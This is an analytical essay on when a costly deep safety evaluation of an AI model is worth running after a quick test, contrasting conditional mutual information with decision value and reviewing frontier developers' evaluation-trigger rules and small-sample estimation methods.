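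A change in the stakes can make a test worthless without changing how many bits of information it gives. If releasing a dangerous model with standard safeguards loses 1,000, the developer should drop the extra safeguards only when the probability that the model is dangerous is below 1%. That probability is 3.4% after a negative result on test A alone and 5.3% after a negative result on test B alone. Neither result would change the decision, so each test is worth nothing by itself. Two negative results together lower the probability to 0.8%, which makes the pair worth 1.08. The tests are therefore worth more together than separately, even though the information they give overlaps.

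Amin and colleagues describe the reverse situation in medicine, where a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's justifies treatment alone, but the two together can. Tuisov likewise warns that a step with no immediate value may be worth taking because it makes a later step useful. An evaluator who values each test separately can therefore reject two tests that would be worth running together.

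One answer can give more bits of information than another and still be worth less by any factor. Tuisov proves this with a decision-maker who has to guess two unrelated facts. The first is as uncertain as a coin toss, but a wrong guess about it does almost no harm. The second is probably false, and a wrong guess about it does a lot of harm. Suppose the second fact has a 10% chance of being true and a wrong guess about it is 100 times as harmful. Settling the first fact gives 1 bit and settling the second gives only 0.47, yet the second answer is worth 20 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the harm from a wrong guess about the first fact shrinks. Similarly, a week of red-teaming could settle an open question about a model when the answer has no bearing on the model's release.

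Information does put a ceiling on value. Tuisov proves the bound for losses between zero and some maximum. With two actions it takes this form:

value ≤ range of the loss difference × √(information in nats / 2)

Standard safeguards lose 90 more than extra safeguards if the model is dangerous and 10 less if it is safe, so the difference in loss has a range of 100. After a negative result on A, B would provide 0.063 bits (0.044 nats) of information about whether the model is dangerous. The upper bound on B's value is therefore 100 × √(0.044/2) = 14.8, and its true value is 1.52.

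The proof shows why the bound is loose. A result that moves the probability of danger by one percentage point can reduce the loss by at most 1 unit. After a negative A, B's result moves the probability by 4.7 points on average, so B can't be worth more than 4.7 units. The rest of the proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far a given amount of information can move a probability. This limit is conservative and raises the upper bound on B's value from 4.7 to 14.8 units.

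With stakes this high, the bound rarely rules out a test. It would fall below B's cost of 1 only if B gave less than about 0.0003 bits. The value of a perfect answer is a better ceiling because it is only 3.1 after a negative A and takes one line to calculate. The information bound also can't show that a test is worth running, since it limits the value of a test that gives very little information, but a test that gives a lot may still be worth nothing.

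There is some evidence from practice, though not yet from safety tests, that better predictions can fail to improve a decision. Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026), in *From Association to Decision Value*, studied a quick audit for choosing robot training data. The audit gives the program that generates the data the same scene twice with opposite goals and records how often its first move changes. On 80 held-out datasets, adding the audit to a simpler predictor reduced the average error in predicting the trained models' performance from 0.110 to 0.096. But when the researchers used the predictions to pick the best 16 datasets, adding the audit lowered the average performance of their picks from 0.838 to 0.811. The choice depended only on which datasets ranked highest, and the lower average error did not improve that ranking.

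The finding is suggestive at most. The estimated gain in information was 0.059 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the audit may have added little information. The study also used only one simulator. Still, Serikbayev and colleagues fixed the selection rule before they saw the results, and few evaluators of AI models have checked whether their tests improve a decision.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, had more success with a measure that starts from the decision. They reason that any information people use will show up in their decisions, so they treat people's existing decisions as the earlier result and calculate how much a new signal could improve on them. In their online experiment, the AI model that scored higher on this measure improved people's decisions more. An evaluator could similarly ask how much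 B would improve the decisions of the people who approve releases, who may know things that A's result doesn't show. That would require a record of many past decisions, which few organisations have.

### Tests that every decision-maker would prefer

Sometimes one test is better than another whatever the stakes. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions around 1951. One source of information about a target is less informative than another if someone who had only the better source could produce the worse one by discarding detail or adding noise. By Blackwell's theorem, the better source then allows an expected loss at least as low in every decision about the target. Conversely, if a source is at least as good for every such decision, it can be degraded into the other. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this ordering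 to compare sets of training data.

Some comparisons between safety tests are clear. A benchmark's full score is at least as informative as its pass-or-fail verdict, and two tests together are at least as informative as either alone.

Tests A and B can't be ranked in this way. To turn B into a test with A's sensitivity of 90%, an evaluator would have to relabel half of B's negative results as positive at random, which would push the false-positive rate up to 55%, far above A's 30%. Degrading A until its sensitivity matches B's 80% leaves a false-positive rate of 27%, far above B's 10%. Which test is better therefore depends on the threshold. With a prior of 20% and one test to choose, the answer is:

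| Decision threshold p* | Which test is worth more |
|---|---|
| Below 3.4% | Neither has any value |
| 3.4% to 5.3% | Only A has value |
| 5.3% to 11.1% | Both have value, A more |
| 11.1% to 42.9% | Both have value, B more |
| 42.9% to 66.7% | Only B has value |
| Above 66.7% | Neither has any value |

The values of 3.8 and 3.6 are close because the developer's 10% threshold is just inside the range where A is worth more.

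One yes-or-no test beats another for everybody only if its positive result is at least as strong a sign of danger and its negative result is at least as strong a sign of safety. B has the stronger positive result (66.7% against 42.9%) and A has the stronger negative result (3.4% against 5.3%), so neither beats the other for everybody. Most pairs fail this condition because tests that work in different ways tend to have different strengths. The condition is stricter when tests give scores instead of yes-or-no results, because one test must then do at least as well as the other at every false-alarm rate.

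Mutual information always agrees with Blackwell's ordering where that ordering applies, because degrading a source never adds information about the target. It also ranks sources that Blackwell's ordering can't compare, but that ranking can be wrong for a particular decision-maker. Here it ranks B above A, even though A is the better choice for every threshold between 3.4% and 11.1%.

### The case for using CMI anyway

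Those who prefer CMI can reply that nobody has a loss table. A developer, a regulator and the public would disagree about how bad it would be to release a dangerous model, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, and a value calculated from one party's figures would not convince the others. Calculating CMI requires only probabilities, not losses. The results of a deep test may also help people whose decisions the evaluator can't foresee, such as a customer choosing a supplier or a government drafting a law.

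Zheng and colleagues use mutual information for a similar reason. Developers often judge training data by how well a model trained on it does on a particular benchmark, which favours data that merely resembles the benchmark. In experiments on two standard image datasets, benchmark scores sometimes rose after changes that made the data less informative, while mutual information fell.

If CMI is zero, B can't improve any decision about Y for anyone who already has A's result. If it is above zero, B would help at one or more decision thresholds.

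This argument is weak because there may be nobody whose decision the result would change. An institute that ranked tests by bits would choose B over A for the developer in the example, and so pay ten times as much for a test that is worth less. It would also tend to pay for deep tests where uncertainty is greatest, even though every possible result there may lead to the same action. Ranking by bits also involves a choice of stakes, because it adopts the forecaster's penalty, which no developer or regulator faces.

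Disagreement about losses is a reason to try several loss tables, though the answer often changes less from table to table than one might expect. In the example, the choice between A and B depends only on whether the threshold is above or below 11.1%. A regulator who sets the threshold at 4% and a developer who sets it at 10% disagree widely about the losses, but both should choose A.

When several users need a result, the evaluator can add up what it is worth to each. Evaluation B costs 1 and is worth 0.88 to one developer who already has A's result. If a second company is about to offer the same model to its customers, with the same losses at stake, B is worth 1.76 to the two together, and they should share the cost.

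CMI remains useful for ruling out tests that add no information, and for research whose users aren't yet known. When a test has to justify its cost by its effect on a particular release decision, value of information is the better measure, even if it is calculated from a rough loss table.

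## How the worth of a deep test depends on the quick result

Test B adds 0.202 bits after A and lowers the expected loss by 0.88, but both figures are averages over A's two results. An evaluator who is deciding whether to run B has one particular result in hand and needs the figures for that result. If a stands for the result, the information B gives after it is

I(Y;B|A=a) = H(Y|A=a) − H(Y|B, A=a)

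This is the uncertainty about Y once A's result is known, minus the average uncertainty left once B's result is known too. After a positive A the uncertainty is 0.985 bits, and B lowers it to 0.592 whichever way B comes out, a gain of 0.394 bits before rounding. After a negative A there are only 0.216 bits of uncertainty to begin with. B leaves 0.153 of them on average, so it gives 0.063 bits. CMI is the average of the two gains, weighted by how often each result of A occurs:

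I(Y;B|A) = 0.42 × 0.394 + 0.58 × 0.063 = 0.202 bits

B gives about six times as much information after a positive A as after a negative one, but it has value only after the negative:

| | A positive | A negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger before B | 42.9% | 3.4% |
| After a positive B | 85.7% | 22.2% |
| After a negative B | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Information from B | 0.394 bits | 0.063 bits |
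| Value of B | 0 | 1.52 |

After a positive result on A, either result on B leaves the probability above the 10% threshold, so B is worth nothing to the developer, even though it removes 40% of the remaining uncertainty.

After a negative A, a positive B raises the probability above the threshold, and switching to extra safeguards then saves 22.2 − 10 = 12.2 on average. B comes back positive 12.4% of the time, so it is worth 1.52, which is more than its cost of 1. The developer in the example should therefore run the deep test if the quick test is negative and skip it if the quick test is positive.

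### When extra safeguards cost more

That advice depends on the 10% threshold. If extra safeguards cost 30 instead of 10, perhaps because the developer would have to check every customer's identity, the threshold p* rises to 30% and the pattern reverses.

After a positive A, the developer still starts with extra safeguards, since the probability of 42.9% is above the 30% threshold. But a negative B now lowers the probability to 14.3%. Standard safeguards would then lose 14.3 on average, against 30 for extra safeguards, so switching to standard safeguards reduces the average loss by 15.7. B comes out negative 60% of the time after a positive A, so it is worth 9.43. After a negative A, a positive B raises the probability only to 22.2%, which is no longer enough to justify extra safeguards, so B is worth nothing.

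The probabilities are unchanged and B gives the same number of bits as before, but the developer now uses B for a different purpose. B is useful for catching dangerous models that A missed when extra safeguards are cheap, and for clearing safe models that A flagged by mistake when those safeguards are expensive.

B can change the decision only if the threshold p* lies between the probability after a negative B and the probability after a positive B. That range is 14.3% to 85.7% after a positive A, and 0.8% to 22.2% after a negative A. The ranges overlap, so with a threshold of 18%, for example, B has some value after either result of A, though not necessarily enough to cover its cost.

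### The range in which a test is worth its cost

The same reasoning works for any probability p of danger before running B, whether or not it comes from test A. With the original losses of 90 for a miss and 10 for a false alarm, p* is 10%.

If p is below 10%, the developer would use standard safeguards without B. B catches 80% of dangerous models, and each catch saves 90, so the expected saving is 0.8 × 90 × p = 72p. B also raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models, each of which wastes 10, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 × (1 − p) = 1 − p. The value of B is the difference:

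value below p* = 72p − (1 − p) = 73p − 1

If p is above 10%, the developer would use extra safeguards without B. B correctly clears 90% of safe models, and each saves 10, for an expected saving of 9(1 − p). But B also clears 20% of dangerous models, and each of those loses 90, for an expected loss of 18p:

value above p* = 9(1 − p) − 18p = 9 − 27p

Where either formula gives a negative number, the true value is zero, because the developer can ignore B's result. B is worth its cost of 1 when 73p − 1 is at least 1, which requires p to be at least 2/73, and when 9 − 27p is at least 1, which requires p to be at most 8/27. The developer should therefore run B when the probability of danger is between 2.7% and 29.6%. A few points along the way show how differently information and value behave:

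| Probability of danger before B | Information from B | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.019 bits | 0 |
| 3.4% (after a negative A) | 0.063 bits | 1.52 |
| 10% (the threshold) | 0.163 bits | 6.30 |
| 20% (before any test) | 0.275 bits | 3.60 |
| 42.9% (after a positive A) | 0.394 bits | 0 |

The value of B peaks at the threshold, where the developer is indifferent between the two actions and any evidence would decide between them, whereas the information B provides keeps rising until the probability is close to one half. Even at the threshold, B is worth only 6.3 units, or about $12 million at $1.9 million a unit, so the developer should never pay more than that for it. A higher cost also narrows the range of probabilities at which B is worth running. If B cost 2 units, the developer should run it only when the probability is between 4.1% and 25.9%, and a negative result on A would no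 longer justify running it.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets it out for a doctor who can withhold a treatment, give it, or order a test first. The test is worth running only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the "testing threshold", the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. If extra safeguards take the place of treatment, the developer's two thresholds are 2.7% and 29.6%. Pauker and Kassirer also counted the harm that a test can do to the patient. The nearest equivalent for a white-box audit is the risk that the developer's secrets leak, which should be included in the cost of B.

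### What triggers a deep test under developers' rules

Several developers have written rules for when to go beyond quick tests. These rules rely on test scores and expert judgement and don't state a probability of danger, but one can still work out which probabilities and losses would justify them.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with pass marks that the company fixes in advance. "Deep dives" can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal leaders who review the scores, has three options:

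- It can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can decide that the model hasn't crossed one. If the scores stayed below the marks, it may recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a deep dive, if it needs more evidence to make a recommendation.

The group therefore orders a deep dive when it needs more evidence. A low score can end the testing, but a high score doesn't automatically lead to a deep dive, because the group can go straight to safeguards. Even when the scores suggest that a model may be near "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two capability levels, the group decides whether and when to order one.

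This version of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI still applied it on September 1, 2026, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. By November, it also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

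In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it meets Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework uses the same two kinds of test but is more explicit about what a score means. A low score on some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it. OpenAI has nonetheless treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. In the terms of the example, it acted like a developer with a low p* who adds safeguards after a positive A without waiting for B.

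Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, whatever the quick tests show. The company may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To judge this, the company looks at the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may run lightweight versions of its safety tests.

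Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyzes it more closely, with internal and external experts "as needed". If the model is still far from the dangerous level, the company may move the alert threshold. So either a first release or a positive quick result can lead to a closer analysis.

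METR has drafted two policies for developers to adapt. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for companies whose models are well behind the best, and it comes closest to testing deeply only after a positive. The developer starts with low-cost benchmarks of general ability, biology, hacking and AI research. Reaching the set score on any of them, or training specially on chemical or biological data, triggers intensive evaluations. These can include trials in which people without the relevant expertise attempt harmless versions of weapons work, with and without the model. From then on, the developer repeats the intensive evaluations at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.)

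METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (last updated August 2025) draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though METR warns that it may not follow the code in every respect. Under the framework, developers run lighter-touch evaluations at certain points, for example at each doubling of effective compute, at the end of each post-training phase, or before a model gets new tools. They carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market and again whenever its capabilities change materially. The lighter evaluations may reveal such a change, but the full assessment before release is required whatever their results.

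METR's version of the European rules includes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with an established safety record. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from small differences that add no material risk. It must also create no new risk scenarios and differ in no other way that could materially increase the risk. The developer may then run lighter evaluations and use outside evaluators less. Under these rules, a negative result on a quick test can therefore replace a deep test only by comparison with a model already cleared.

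Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, does not specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, because Anthropic considers it too early to do so. Its recommendations for the industry therefore require developers to make a strong argument for safety and let them choose the tests. The version in force in May 2025 was more definite, allowing Anthropic to deploy a model that passed a capability threshold only after applying stronger safeguards and running a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model needed no further safeguards.

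### When testing only after a positive makes sense

A developer who deep-tests only after a positive is doing the opposite of what the running example recommends. The rule can still be right for a developer with a different threshold. With the prior at 20%, the loss from releasing a dangerous model at 100 and the cost of B at 1, varying the cost of extra safeguards gives these results:

| Decision threshold p* | When B is worth its cost |
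|---|---|
| Below 1.9% | Never |
| 1.9% to 14.2% | Only after a negative A |
| 14.2% to 16.0% | Never |
| 16.0% to 83.2% | Only after a positive A |
| Above 83.2% | Never |

The rule makes sense if the threshold is between 16% and 83%. With a threshold in that range, the developer would release a model with standard safeguards even if it had a 15% chance of being dangerous. Whether that is reckless depends on how much harm would follow.

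OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If extra safeguards still cost 10 units ($19 million), B is worth its cost after a positive A only if the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model is below about 58 units ($111 million). For a harm of $100 billion, that means the release must have less than about a 0.1% chance of causing it. Nobody knows that chance precisely. A developer could defend a high threshold if it thinks that few people would misuse the capability and that most of those would fail, but not if it thinks misuse is likely.

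The prior matters as much as the threshold. Suppose p* is 10% again, but only 5% of models are dangerous instead of 20%. A positive A now raises the probability to 13.6%, which is inside the range where B is worth its cost, and B is worth 5.3. A negative A lowers it to 0.7%, where even a positive B would raise it to only 5.7%, so B is worth nothing. With the original losses, the break-even points for the prior are:

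| Prior probability of danger | When B is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9% | Never |
| 0.9% to 12.3% | Only after a positive A |
| 12.3% to 16.5% | Never |
| 16.5% to 74.7% | Only after a negative A |
| Above 74.7% | Never |

This is probably the best justification for the rule in METR's template, because a developer well behind the frontier has good reason to think its models are safe. It also fits the situation OpenAI described in April 2025, when its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

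But the company expected that to change soon, and in September 2026 it rated Astra Critical. As models improve, a prior of 5% can become 20%. A developer who keeps the rule that was right for weaker models would then run the deep test on models that need extra safeguards anyway, and skip those where a missed danger is now likely enough to matter.

The developer can avoid part of this problem by lowering the pass mark on the quick test. The scores that trigger intensive evaluations under METR's template are deliberately far below those of human experts and leading models. A lower mark produces more false alarms but fewer misses. Suppose it raised A's sensitivity to 99% and its false-positive rate to 50%. With a prior of 20%, a negative A would leave a 0.5% probability of danger, and even a positive B would raise that only to 3.8%, below the 10% threshold. Stopping after a negative A would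 be right, provided that a low score reflects what the model can do. OpenAI assumes that it may not, and treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

### Reasons for the rules that the formula leaves out

The value formulas assume that there are only two actions and that extra safeguards remove all the harm. Real developers can also hold a model back, and real safeguards can fail. Suppose extra safeguards lose 10 if the model is safe but 30 if it is dangerous, because some users get around them. Suppose also that holding the model back loses 20 in either case:

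| | Model dangerous (Y=1) | Model safe (Y=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Release with standard safeguards | 100 | 0 |
| Release with extra safeguards | 30 | 10 |
| Hold the model back | 20 | 20 |

If A is positive, extra safeguards are still the best choice, with an expected loss of 18.6. If B is then positive too, the probability of danger rises to 85.7% and the expected loss with extra safeguards rises to 27.1. The developer should then hold the model back, which reduces the expected loss by 7.1. B is positive 40% of the time after a positive A, so running it is worth 2.86. After a negative A, B is worth 0.97, just under its cost. In this version of the example, the developer should therefore run B only after a positive A, even with a prior of 20% and a fairly low threshold for extra safeguards. A deep test after a positive quick result can be worthwhile when it could call for a stronger response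 than extra safeguards.

OpenAI tested Astra further after a positive result. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that on August 7, 2026, internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It then gathered more evidence, ran additional evaluations, and confirmed the rating on September 1.

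The precautions were burdensome. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August. The additional evaluations could therefore have been worth running even though the company had already acted on the first warning. A negative result could have justified lifting some of the restrictions, much as a negative B does when extra safeguards cost 30, and a positive result could have justified keeping Astra from the public, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

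A deep test can also cost less after a positive quick result, if the developer adds extra safeguards straight away and sells the model while the test is under way. METR's 2025 draft allows for this with biological and chemical weapons. The developer presumes that a model is dangerous if its scores on biology benchmarks match those of earlier models whose developers took precautions. Later evidence, such as a laboratory trial with human participants, can overturn the presumption. But a lower cost helps only if the test could change the decision. With a threshold of 10%, B can't clear a model that A has flagged, so making B cheaper doesn't help.

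Some developers may need a deep test because nobody in the company would accept expensive safeguards based on a benchmark alone. If such a developer would otherwise release the model with standard safeguards after a positive A, its expected loss would be 42.9. Running B and following its result lowers the loss to 12.6, so B is worth 30.3 to this developer. Adding extra safeguards after a positive A without running B would lower the loss further, to 10, but the evaluator may not be able to persuade the developer to do that.

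Deep tests also help developers judge their quick tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this as the purpose of deep dives, since frequent releases force the company to rely on automated tests and it needs to know that they measure the right things. The value formulas count only the decision about the current model, so they leave out this benefit to later models. The benefit is a reason to deep-test some models even after a negative quick result, because a developer who deep-tests only after positives will find the quick test's false alarms but not its misses.

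### Private and public losses

So far, the loss of 100 from releasing a dangerous model has covered the harm to everyone. A developer may bear only part of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its reputation. If it bears a quarter, its own loss is 25, while extra safeguards still cost it 10, so its threshold is 10/25, or 40%.

After a positive A, the probability of danger is 42.9%, and the developer uses extra safeguards, though only just. A negative B would lower the probability to 14.3%. Standard safeguards would then lose the developer 3.6 on average, so it would drop the extra ones and save 6.4. This happens 60% of the time, which makes B worth 3.86. After a negative A, a positive B raises the probability to 22.2%, far below 40%, and B is worth nothing. The developer wants B only after a positive, while the public, with its threshold of 10%, gains from B only after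 a negative:

| | Value to the developer (harm of 25) | Value to the public (harm of 100) if it chose the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| B after a positive A | 3.86 | 0 |
| B after a negative A | 0 | 1.52 |

Because the developer decides, running B after a positive result makes the public worse off. Without B, the developer would use extra safeguards, at a loss of 10. With B, the developer drops them after a negative result, and the public then faces a 14.3% chance of losing 100. The public's expected loss rises from 10 to 12.6, not counting the cost of the test. To outsiders, the developer would appear to be responding carefully to a warning sign by ordering a more thorough test.

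This matters even when the developer bears more than a quarter of the harm. Running B after a negative A is worth its cost to the developer only if it bears at least 81% of the harm, while running B after a positive A becomes worth its cost once that share falls below 58%. A trigger rule may therefore reflect how much of the harm the developer expects to bear, even if it looks like a technical choice about testing.

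A developer might also count only a quarter of the harm because the rest would happen anyway. If competitors sell equally capable models with weak safeguards, and three quarters of the harm would occur without the developer's release, then the release adds only 25. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the public's loss from the release is now also 25, so the developer's choices are right for everybody.

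Developers take this into account. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic argues that the risk from the industry as a whole is what matters. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe.

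The argument is sound for one developer that can't influence the others, but it becomes dangerous when every developer uses it. Four companies could each decide that their own release adds little to the harm, although together they could prevent most of it. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. When a developer claims a low loss, an outside evaluator should therefore ask whether the rest of the harm would happen anyway or would fall on somebody else.

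If the harm falls on somebody else, paying for the deep test doesn't solve the problem. A government could offer to fund B after every negative A, but a developer with a threshold of 40% would still release the model with standard safeguards after a positive B, because 22.2% is below that threshold. The developer would add extra safeguards only if it bore more than 45% of the harm. A rule that requires a deep test after a negative quick test must therefore also require extra safeguards if the deep test is positive.

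## Estimating the information from few models

The calculations so far have taken the error rates of A and B as given. In practice, evaluators have to estimate them from models that took both tests and whose true status is known. Deep tests are expensive, so there are often at most a few dozen such models, many from the same families. Evaluators may also be unsure which past models were dangerous, but we assume for now that they know.

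Suppose 20 models qualify, with results close to what the running example would produce:

| | B positive | B negative |
|---|---|---|
| A positive, dangerous | 3 | 1 |
| A positive, safe | 0 | 4 |
| A negative, dangerous | 0 | 0 |
| A negative, safe | 1 | 11 |

The simplest estimate of the conditional mutual information (CMI) treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. Statisticians call it the plug-in estimate. Of the eight models that tested positive on A, half are dangerous, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If B is also positive, all three models are dangerous and no uncertainty is left. If B is negative, one in five is dangerous, which leaves 0.722 bits. On average B lowers the uncertainty in this group from 1 bit to 5/8 × 0.722 = 0.451 bits. All twelve models that tested negative on A are safe, so B has no uncertainty to remove there. The estimate is

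(8/20) × (1 − 0.451) + (12/20) × 0 = 0.220 bits

This is close to the true figure of 0.202, but a worthless B could have produced the same number.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

If B were a coin toss, the estimate would be zero only if heads came up equally often among the four dangerous and the four safe models that tested positive on A, which would happen 27% of the time. In the other 73% of cases, the coin would seem to carry information about danger. These errors don't cancel out, because the plug-in estimate can't go below zero. For these 20 models, the estimate would average 0.049 bits.

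*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives formulas for the size of this error. With N models, the plug-in method underestimates the uncertainty about a yes-or-no target by about 1/(2N) nats for each possible combination of results the evaluator conditions on. A has two possible results, so the estimate of H(Y|A) is too low by about 1/N nats. A and B together have four, so the estimate of H(Y|A,B) is too low by about 2/N nats. CMI is H(Y|A) minus H(Y|A,B), so its estimate is too high by about 1/N nats. With 20 models, the error is about 0.05 nats, or 0.072 bits.

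The scatter around that average matters more. When B is useless, 2N times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, by Wilks' theorem. With 20 models, the estimate for a useless B will therefore exceed about 0.216 bits one time in twenty, which is more than the 0.202 bits that the real B provides.

The same theory gives the number of models an evaluator would need. Detecting a CMI of 0.202 bits with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of mistaking a useless test for an informative one, takes about 35 independent models. The number needed is inversely proportional to the CMI, so detecting 0.05 bits would take about 140.

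All these figures are large-sample approximations, which work when every combination of results contains several models of each kind. Here one combination is often empty. Only 2% of models in the running example are both dangerous and negative on A, so about two in three samples of 20 contain none. With no such models in the sample, the twelve safe models could contribute nothing, so the coin toss scored 0.049 bits instead of the predicted 0.072.

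That gap is serious for the developer in the example, because B has value only after a negative result from A. If the sample includes no dangerous models that A missed, B will seem to add nothing after a negative result. An evaluator would need 149 models for a 95% chance of including at least one such model. With 35 models, they could probably show that B adds information, but about four fifths of that information comes after a positive result from A, when the developer would use extra safeguards anyway.

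Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, found that formulas of this kind can fail in practice. They studied audits that look for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A standard formula based on the bell curve gave the number of questions to check, but the samples it prescribed were small, and it was miscalibrated in all nine cases they tested directly. Simulating the actual test corrected the estimates, which then erred on the cautious side. An evaluator can do the same by simulating thousands of samples of 20 models with assumed error rates and counting how often the analysis detects the pattern built into the data.

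### Subtracting the bias

The oldest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, subtracts the expected error. Here that gives 0.220 − 0.072 = 0.147 bits, calculated from the unrounded values. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) recommends an adjustment when some combinations never occur in the data. In this sample, no model that tested negative on A is dangerous, so that group can't inflate the estimate. The amount subtracted therefore falls by half, which gives 0.183 bits.

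Bâ proves that the correction leaves the variance unchanged for large samples, so an evaluator who drew an unlucky sample still has a misleading figure after subtracting 0.072 from it.

The correction also fails when there are many categories and few data points. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of small neural networks, the correction averaged a harmless 0.114 bits when there were few categories per data point. With more than about 0.3 categories per data point, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although information can't be negative. Three more sophisticated corrections also failed, but they produced no impossible values to alert the researchers.

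An evaluator can easily end up in this regime by conditioning on A's full score instead of its verdict. If they sort the scores of 20 models into ten bands, the large-sample formula gives a bias of 0.36 bits, but with two models per band the formula itself is no longer reliable. The full score contains more information about danger than the verdict does, but in a small sample, conditioning on it makes it harder to estimate how much B adds.

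### Shuffling the deep test's results

A second approach lets the data show how a useless B would have scored:

1. Sort the models into groups by their result on A.
2. Within each group, deal out B's results again at random.
3. Calculate the plug-in estimate from the shuffled data.
4. Repeat many times, or go through every possible arrangement if there are few.
5. Compare the real estimate with the shuffled ones.

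Shuffling within groups preserves A's relationship with danger and with B. It removes only the information about danger that B adds to A, which is what CMI measures.

In the sample, B was positive for three of the eight models that tested positive on A. There are 56 ways to assign three positives to eight models. In four of them, all three positives fall on dangerous models, as in the sample. In another four, they all fall on safe models, which would give the same estimate. A useless B would therefore match the sample's estimate in 8 of 56 arrangements, or 14% of the time. Although B does add information, these results don't show it by the usual 5% standard.

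The shuffled estimates average 0.048 bits. Subtracting that from 0.220 gives 0.171, a correction that doesn't depend on the large-sample formula.

The method assumes that if B were useless, any model in a group could equally well have received any other model's result on B. This fails if, for example, the newer models in the group are both more dangerous and more likely to have taken a stricter version of B. Shuffling is also impossible if every model has a different score on A, because each group then contains only one model.

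### Measuring the gain in prediction

CMI is also how much a forecaster who already has A's result can expect to lower their log loss by learning B's. *Conditional mutual information is just log-loss gain* uses this identity to estimate CMI. The analyst fits one statistical model to predict danger from A and another to predict it from both A and B, then subtracts the second model's average log loss from the first's.

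The difference equals the CMI only if both sets of predictions are the true probabilities. Fitted predictions are not, and their loss is too low on the data used to fit them because they have also fitted the noise in those data. The predictor that uses both tests can fit more of the noise, so its loss is understated by more. This makes the apparent gain from adding B too large, and B would seem to help even if it were useless.

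Cross-fitting avoids this by testing every prediction on data that was not used to fit the predictor. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, fits both predictors on four of them, and records the difference in loss on the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the differences to get the estimate. In the earlier simulation of two predictors, which used 8,000 cases, the estimate matched the true value of 0.084 nats to three decimal places. It stayed within about one standard error of the true value as the second predictor became increasingly redundant.

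With only twenty models, the natural choice is to hold out one at a time. One dangerous model tested positive on A and negative on B, and the four other models with those results were all safe. When the dangerous model is held out, a predictor fitted to raw frequencies would give it zero probability of being dangerous, so the log loss would be infinite.

Adding one imaginary dangerous model and one imaginary safe model to every group avoids the infinite loss. The average loss is then 0.537 bits with A alone and 0.428 with both tests, a gain of 0.110, which is well below the true value. Held-out losses include a penalty for poorly estimated probabilities, and this penalty is larger with both tests because the predictor must estimate probabilities for four groups instead of two. In small samples, cross-fitting therefore tends to underestimate what B adds and can return a negative figure. It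 is a good way to show that a test adds information, but a low estimate is not a good reason to drop the test.

### Continuous scores and prior knowledge

When A and B give scores instead of verdicts, an analyst can compare each model with its nearest neighbours, the models with the most similar scores, instead of sorting the scores into bands. B adds information if models with similar scores on both tests share the same status more often than models with similar scores on A alone. The method assumes that the probability of danger barely changes between neighbours. This is harder to satisfy with only 20 models, because even the nearest neighbour may have quite different scores, and each additional test spreads the models further apart.

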